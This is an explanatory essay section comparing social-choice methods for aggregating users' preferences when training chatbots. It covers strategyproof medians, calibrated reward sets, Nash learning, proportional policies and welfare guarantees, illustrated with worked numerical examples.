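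### Decisions that users have to share

A chatbot can give short, blunt answers to a user who wants them and long, gentle answers to another who prefers those, so it doesn't need to aggregate their preferences. A Community Note does require aggregation, because everyone who opens the post sees the same note. A rule against helping people build weapons also has to apply to every user, since it protects people who may never use the chatbot and would be worthless if users could opt out.

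Personalisation reduces the number of questions that need aggregation, but some always remain, because many decisions are partly private and partly shared. Users could choose their own level of hedging, but someone still has to set the minimum for answers about drug doses. The default for new users is also a shared decision, because the developer knows nothing about them yet.

Unlike a published note, a chatbot answers the same question thousands of times, so it can give different people different answers even if it can't tell them apart. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer. Several alternatives to a single score combine users' preferences into a policy, which may spread its probability over many answers.

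### A median on each axis

Taking the median protects a vote on one axis against exaggeration, and an obvious extension is to take a separate median on each of several axes. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply this to reward models in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assuming that how much each labeler likes a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as detail and caution.

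One of their examples shows how adding up labelers' weights gives labelers a reason to lie. Suppose one labeler values only brevity and another only warmth. Response a scores 0.5 on both features, while response b scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labelers honestly report a weight of 1 for the feature they value, a wins with a total of 1 to b's 0.75. If the first labeler also claims to dislike warmth, with a weight of −1, a's total falls to 0.5 and b wins. The first labeler's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. The researchers prove that under one existing method, a single strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

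Their own method is the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes a labeler's recorded choices most probable. The developer:

1. estimates each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons alone
2. draws a region around each estimate that very probably contains the true weights
3. finds the median weight on each feature for every combination of weights in those regions
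4. chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians

The protection against lying also depends on the chatbot being able to set each feature anywhere in its range, regardless of the others. The best policy then sets each feature to the top of its range if the median weight is positive and to the bottom if it is negative. With an odd number of labelers, this amounts to a majority vote on the direction of each feature, so labelers gain nothing by exaggerating.

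The protection is only approximate because the developer has to estimate the weights. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons they provide, so halving that gain takes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons also need to cover everything the chatbot might end up doing, since a lie could shift its behavior in any direction.

Like the median on a single axis, this method ignores how strongly people feel. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss in average welfare shrinks as the number of labelers grows, but their proof relies on the median settling close to the mean. If two thirds of 3,000 labelers weight detail at 0.1 and the rest at −1, the median of 0.1 favours long answers even though the mean of −0.27 favours short ones. Another part of their bound grows with the number of labelers, and if that number doubles, each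 labeler must provide four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

Without additional assumptions, any method that gives labelers no incentive to lie can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of labelers.

The usual objection to medians on several axes is that the result can change when the developer rotates the axes, as it did in the example of detail and caution. The assumption about independent features partly answers this objection. If a chatbot can adjust two features independently, its options form a rectangle whose sides are parallel to those axes. On rotated axes, a high value on one would limit the other. The theorem is therefore a reason to choose axes that the chatbot can control separately. But even detail and caution may not qualify, because a longer answer has more room for caveats, and the features that a language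 model learns are less likely to qualify.

### A set of reward functions

A developer can keep several complete reward functions that disagree, instead of combining users' weights. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give each function a share of the vote. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the first response's share of the vote matches the share of people who prefer it.

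A small set can come close, for the same reason that a small poll can. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error in any one share would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, that limit is 0.01, which means a typical error of at most ten percentage points. But nobody observes people's full preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt.

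They therefore build the set one reward function at a time. The first learns to match the proportion of annotators who chose each response, not only the majority's choice. Each later function learns to correct the remaining errors, and the developer adjusts the voting shares after each addition. On four datasets, sets of two to four functions matched the annotators' split better than any single function could by voting for its higher-scoring response. When 60% of people prefer one response, a single vote has a squared error of at least 0.16. This comparison slightly favors the sets, because the Bradley–Terry formula can also turn a single function's scores into a prediction of 60%. It is still fair for a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring response.

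With the finished set, the developer can have the chatbot show users a response from each function (or merge the responses into one statement), let users pick the function that suits them, or draw a function at random according to its share. Halpern and colleagues prefer small sets partly because they worry that tailoring answers to every individual would create echo chambers.

The functions in a calibrated set may not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose users split evenly between wanting religious and secular comfort after a loss, and also between wanting blunt and gentle feedback on their writing. Two functions could match both splits, one favoring religious comfort and blunt feedback and the other favoring secular comfort and gentle feedback, even if every user who wants religious comfort wants gentle feedback. Halpern and colleagues accept that comparisons without annotators'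 identities cannot reveal the true groups, and aim only to match the split on each pair. Matching the splits is enough if the chatbot draws a new function for every question. But a user who picks a function for its religious comfort would also get its blunt feedback, even if they want gentle feedback.

A calibrated set could also contain a function that represents extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove functions that disagree with people's choices unusually often without losing much calibration. However, they define "unusually often" as a multiple of the best single function's disagreement rate. If the best function disagrees with a third of people's choices, a function would have to disagree with all of them to be three times worse. The theorem is therefore most useful when people largely agree, but that is also when developers least need several functions.

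### Competing without a score

Nash learning trains a model to predict what share of people would prefer one response to another, rather than to score each response. Two copies of the chatbot then compete to give the response that more people prefer. Ideally, training ends at a Nash equilibrium, where neither copy can do better by changing how it responds.

This explains Liu and colleagues' earlier result that, without ties, the chatbot gives only the Condorcet winner if there is one and a mixture of responses otherwise. If one response beats all the others, a copy that gives anything else will lose to a copy that always gives that response. If no response does, a copy that always gives the same response can be beaten, so both copies have to mix.

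In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. At equilibrium, the chatbot gives A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. Each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, not to the number of voters who like it best. With these shares, no rival has an advantage over the mixture.

Liu and colleagues argue that this mixing preserves minority preferences, because Condorcet winners are rare when rankings are random. But if real majorities seldom cycle, as most of the evidence suggests, there will usually be a Condorcet winner, and the chatbot will give only that response. The theorem covers the case where the penalty for drifting from the chatbot's original behaviour is close to zero. A larger penalty would preserve some variety whether or not there is a Condorcet winner.

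Users may reasonably object to random answers. Someone who asks for advice twice could get two different recommendations, and two friends could get opposite answers from the same chatbot. In a majority cycle, though, a fixed answer is also arbitrary, since most people would prefer some other answer to it. The developer could make one draw per user and keep it, so that nobody sees their advice change. That would be acceptable for questions of taste, but not for questions like drug doses, where a random draw could give someone a wrong answer.

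### Answers in proportion to support

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to both reward models and Nash learning because a slim majority can fully determine which answer a chatbot gives. If support for one of two answers rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, a fully optimised chatbot goes from never giving it to always giving it. They want a chatbot to give each answer about as often as people rank it first.

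The simplest way to do this is to pick a user at random and give that person's favourite answer, a rule known as random dictatorship. But pairwise comparisons don't always reveal people's favourites. Suppose half of users rank three answers terse, moderate, exhaustive and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison splits evenly, and nobody's favourite is the moderate answer. If half instead rank them moderate, terse, exhaustive and the other half rank them in the reverse of that order, every comparison still splits evenly, but the moderate answer is the favourite of half the users.

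Comparisons do set an upper limit on the share of users who rank an answer first. Those users choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the lowest share the answer receives in any head-to-head comparison. Kim and colleagues make each answer's probability proportional to this limit. The table applies their rule to the earlier example, in which 30 users most prefer the terse answer, 40 the moderate one and 30 the exhaustive one.

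| Answer | Users who rank it first | Worst head-to-head result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 30% | 30% | 23% |
| Moderate | 40% | 70% | 54% |
| Exhaustive | 30% | 30% | 23% |

Each group gets at least 77% of its proportional share. If the developer knew that these users shared an axis, it could calculate the exact size of each group from the comparisons. On a shared axis, the 30% of users who prefer the terse answer to the moderate one are those whose favorite is the terse answer. The 70% who prefer the moderate answer to the exhaustive one are those whose favorite is either the terse or the moderate answer. The difference, 40%, is the share whose favorite is the moderate answer. A shared axis can therefore be useful even to a developer who rejects majority rule.

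The guarantee becomes much weaker when there are many answers and no known structure. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can always give every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, where M is the number of answers, so the limit for ten answers is 20%. Their rule also limits manipulation but doesn't prevent it. A group with 40% of users could raise the probability of its favourite answer to at most 70% by lying.

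In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional rule gave every group at least 49% of its share, while a reward model and Nash learning each left at least one group with nothing. But people preferred the proportional rule's picks to a randomly chosen film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the reward model. The researchers also describe a parameter that moves the rule gradually towards picking a Condorcet winner, but no value of it fully achieves both proportionality and that aim.

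The evidence from language models is more limited. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on choices made by GPT-4.1, and also used GPT-4.1 to judge which group each answer suited. On a test of style, the worst-served group received 50% of its share, compared with 38% under a standard training method. On a test of expertise, the figures were 14% and 13%.

Another problem with proportionality is that if 2% of users most want a dangerous answer, the chatbot would give it to about one in 50 of the people who ask. Developers could remove such answers first, but they would need a shared rule for which answers to remove, and proportionality doesn't provide one.

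### Effects on each user's welfare

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) start from how a chatbot's choices affect each user. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that users' preferences are weighted sums of features. Whenever the chatbot chooses between two responses, the developer subtracts the second response's features from the first's and multiplies the result by the probability of choosing the first minus 50%. The average over all these choices is the impact vector, which measures how much more of each feature the chatbot delivers than a coin toss would.

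Suppose the first response has two more units of detail than the second and one less unit of caution, and the chatbot picks the first 80% of the time. The choice contributes 0.3 × (2, −1), or (0.6, −0.3). A user who weights both features at 1 gains 0.3, and a user who cares only about caution loses 0.3.

Since each user's welfare is a simple sum, the developer can maximise the average and still guarantee a minimum for everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to counting users more heavily if they would otherwise fall below the minimum. The minimum could be that nobody does worse than with coin tosses. Maximising the average requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, but checking this minimum doesn't, because doubling a user's weights can't turn a gain into a loss.

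This kind of minimum lets groups trade wins across prompts. Suppose group A gains 2 points if it gets its way on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and loses the same amounts if it doesn't. For group B, the figures are 1 and 2. If A is larger, A wins a majority vote on both prompts, so it gains 3 and B loses 3. If A gets its way on the first prompt and B on the second, each gains 1 overall.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the effects of several methods on 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Maximising average welfare, ordinary training and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. Minimum guarantees prevented losses beyond the chosen level but lowered average welfare, mainly because of the few annotators who needed the protection. The estimated losses may be partly noise, because the researchers estimated each person's weights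 from that person's own choices, and Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights did not help predict new choices in a smaller sample from the same dataset.

The approach is also harder for users to check than a single visible rule like the one for Community Notes. Few users could tell whether a minimum applied to 15 estimated features protected them, and someone who loses on one prompt can't see what they gained on others. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and minimums has considerable power, but they reply that ordinary training already sets such weights through the choice of labelers, and that their method at least makes the consequences explicit. That is a good reason to publish the settings, but the researchers leave open who should choose them.

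### Is the disagreement real?

Dividing a chatbot's answers between two groups makes sense only if the groups exist. If each person compares answers only once, the results can't show whether the population is evenly split or whether people are indifferent and had to pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that each person's choice changes from one time to the next. Personalisation might suit a lasting split. If people are indifferent, it might be better to ask the user what they want, and if their choices keep changing, to average out the noise.

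Developers can identify lasting disagreement by asking people the same questions twice. If two different people disagree 50% of the time, but people contradict their earlier answers only 10% of the time, the 40-point gap measures lasting disagreement. Letting people abstain then separates those who waver from those who have no preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that two labels from the same person, on different prompts, are enough to correct training approximately, which is not possible with anonymous data.

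These repeats use up the labeling budget quickly. 12,000 labels are enough to cover 12,000 pairs of responses once, 3,000 pairs if four people judge each one, as a calibrated set might require, or 1,500 if all four judge each pair twice. But the developer doesn't need repeats for every pair and can check a sample of contested prompts first. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data in which the two answers were independent. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

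### One question, two groups

Suppose 100 users ask a chatbot whether to move an ageing parent into a care home. The chatbot can give either of two answers, one stressing the duty to look after parents at home and the other stressing the user's right to a life of their own. Sixty users have a lasting preference for the first answer and 40 for the second.

| Method | What the chatbot returns | Majority users who get their preferred answer | Minority users who get theirs |
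|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, fully optimised | The first answer to everyone | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| Calibrated set, drawn at random | The first answer 60% of the time | About 36 of 60 | About 16 of 40 |
| Calibrated set, shown in full | Both answers to everyone | 60, alongside the other answer | 40, alongside the other answer |
| Proportional policy | The first answer 60% of the time | About 36 of 60 | About 16 of 40 |
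| Personalisation that is right about 75% of users | Each user's predicted favourite | About 45 of 60 | About 30 of 40 |

Nash learning would return the same answer as the single score, because the first answer is the Condorcet winner. If the two groups' preferences are equally strong, guaranteeing that nobody does worse than with a coin toss would require tossing a coin on this prompt, unless the minority could gain on other prompts.

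The single score leads to such one-sided answers only if training makes the chatbot always give the highest-scoring answer. With weaker optimisation, a chatbot that originally gave both answers equally often could end up giving the first about 60% of the time.

Random draws treat the groups more evenly but satisfy only 52 users, eight fewer than the single score, because many people get the answer meant for the other group. Personalisation satisfies more users than the single score only if it guesses correctly for more than 60 of them. That may be hard, given the doubtful results for personal weights on real chatbot data. Even if every guess were correct, users would hear only the view they already favour, which may be poor advice for someone facing this decision.

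Showing both answers avoids the guesswork but takes longer to read. The developer could also add a third answer that weighs both considerations. If everyone ranks it second, the single score still favours the majority's answer, while the proportional rule gives the balanced answer 29% of the time. Giving everyone the balanced answer might be better on average, depending on how much users like it. The developer can't tell that from their rankings and would have to ask them.

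If X instead had to choose one of two notes to publish under a post about care homes, it could not personalise the choice. A proportional draw would pick the minority's note 40% of the time and show it to all 100 readers. Over many posts, each group would get its share of the decisions, but whenever the minority's note won, X would have to tell the other 60 readers that their note had lost a random draw.
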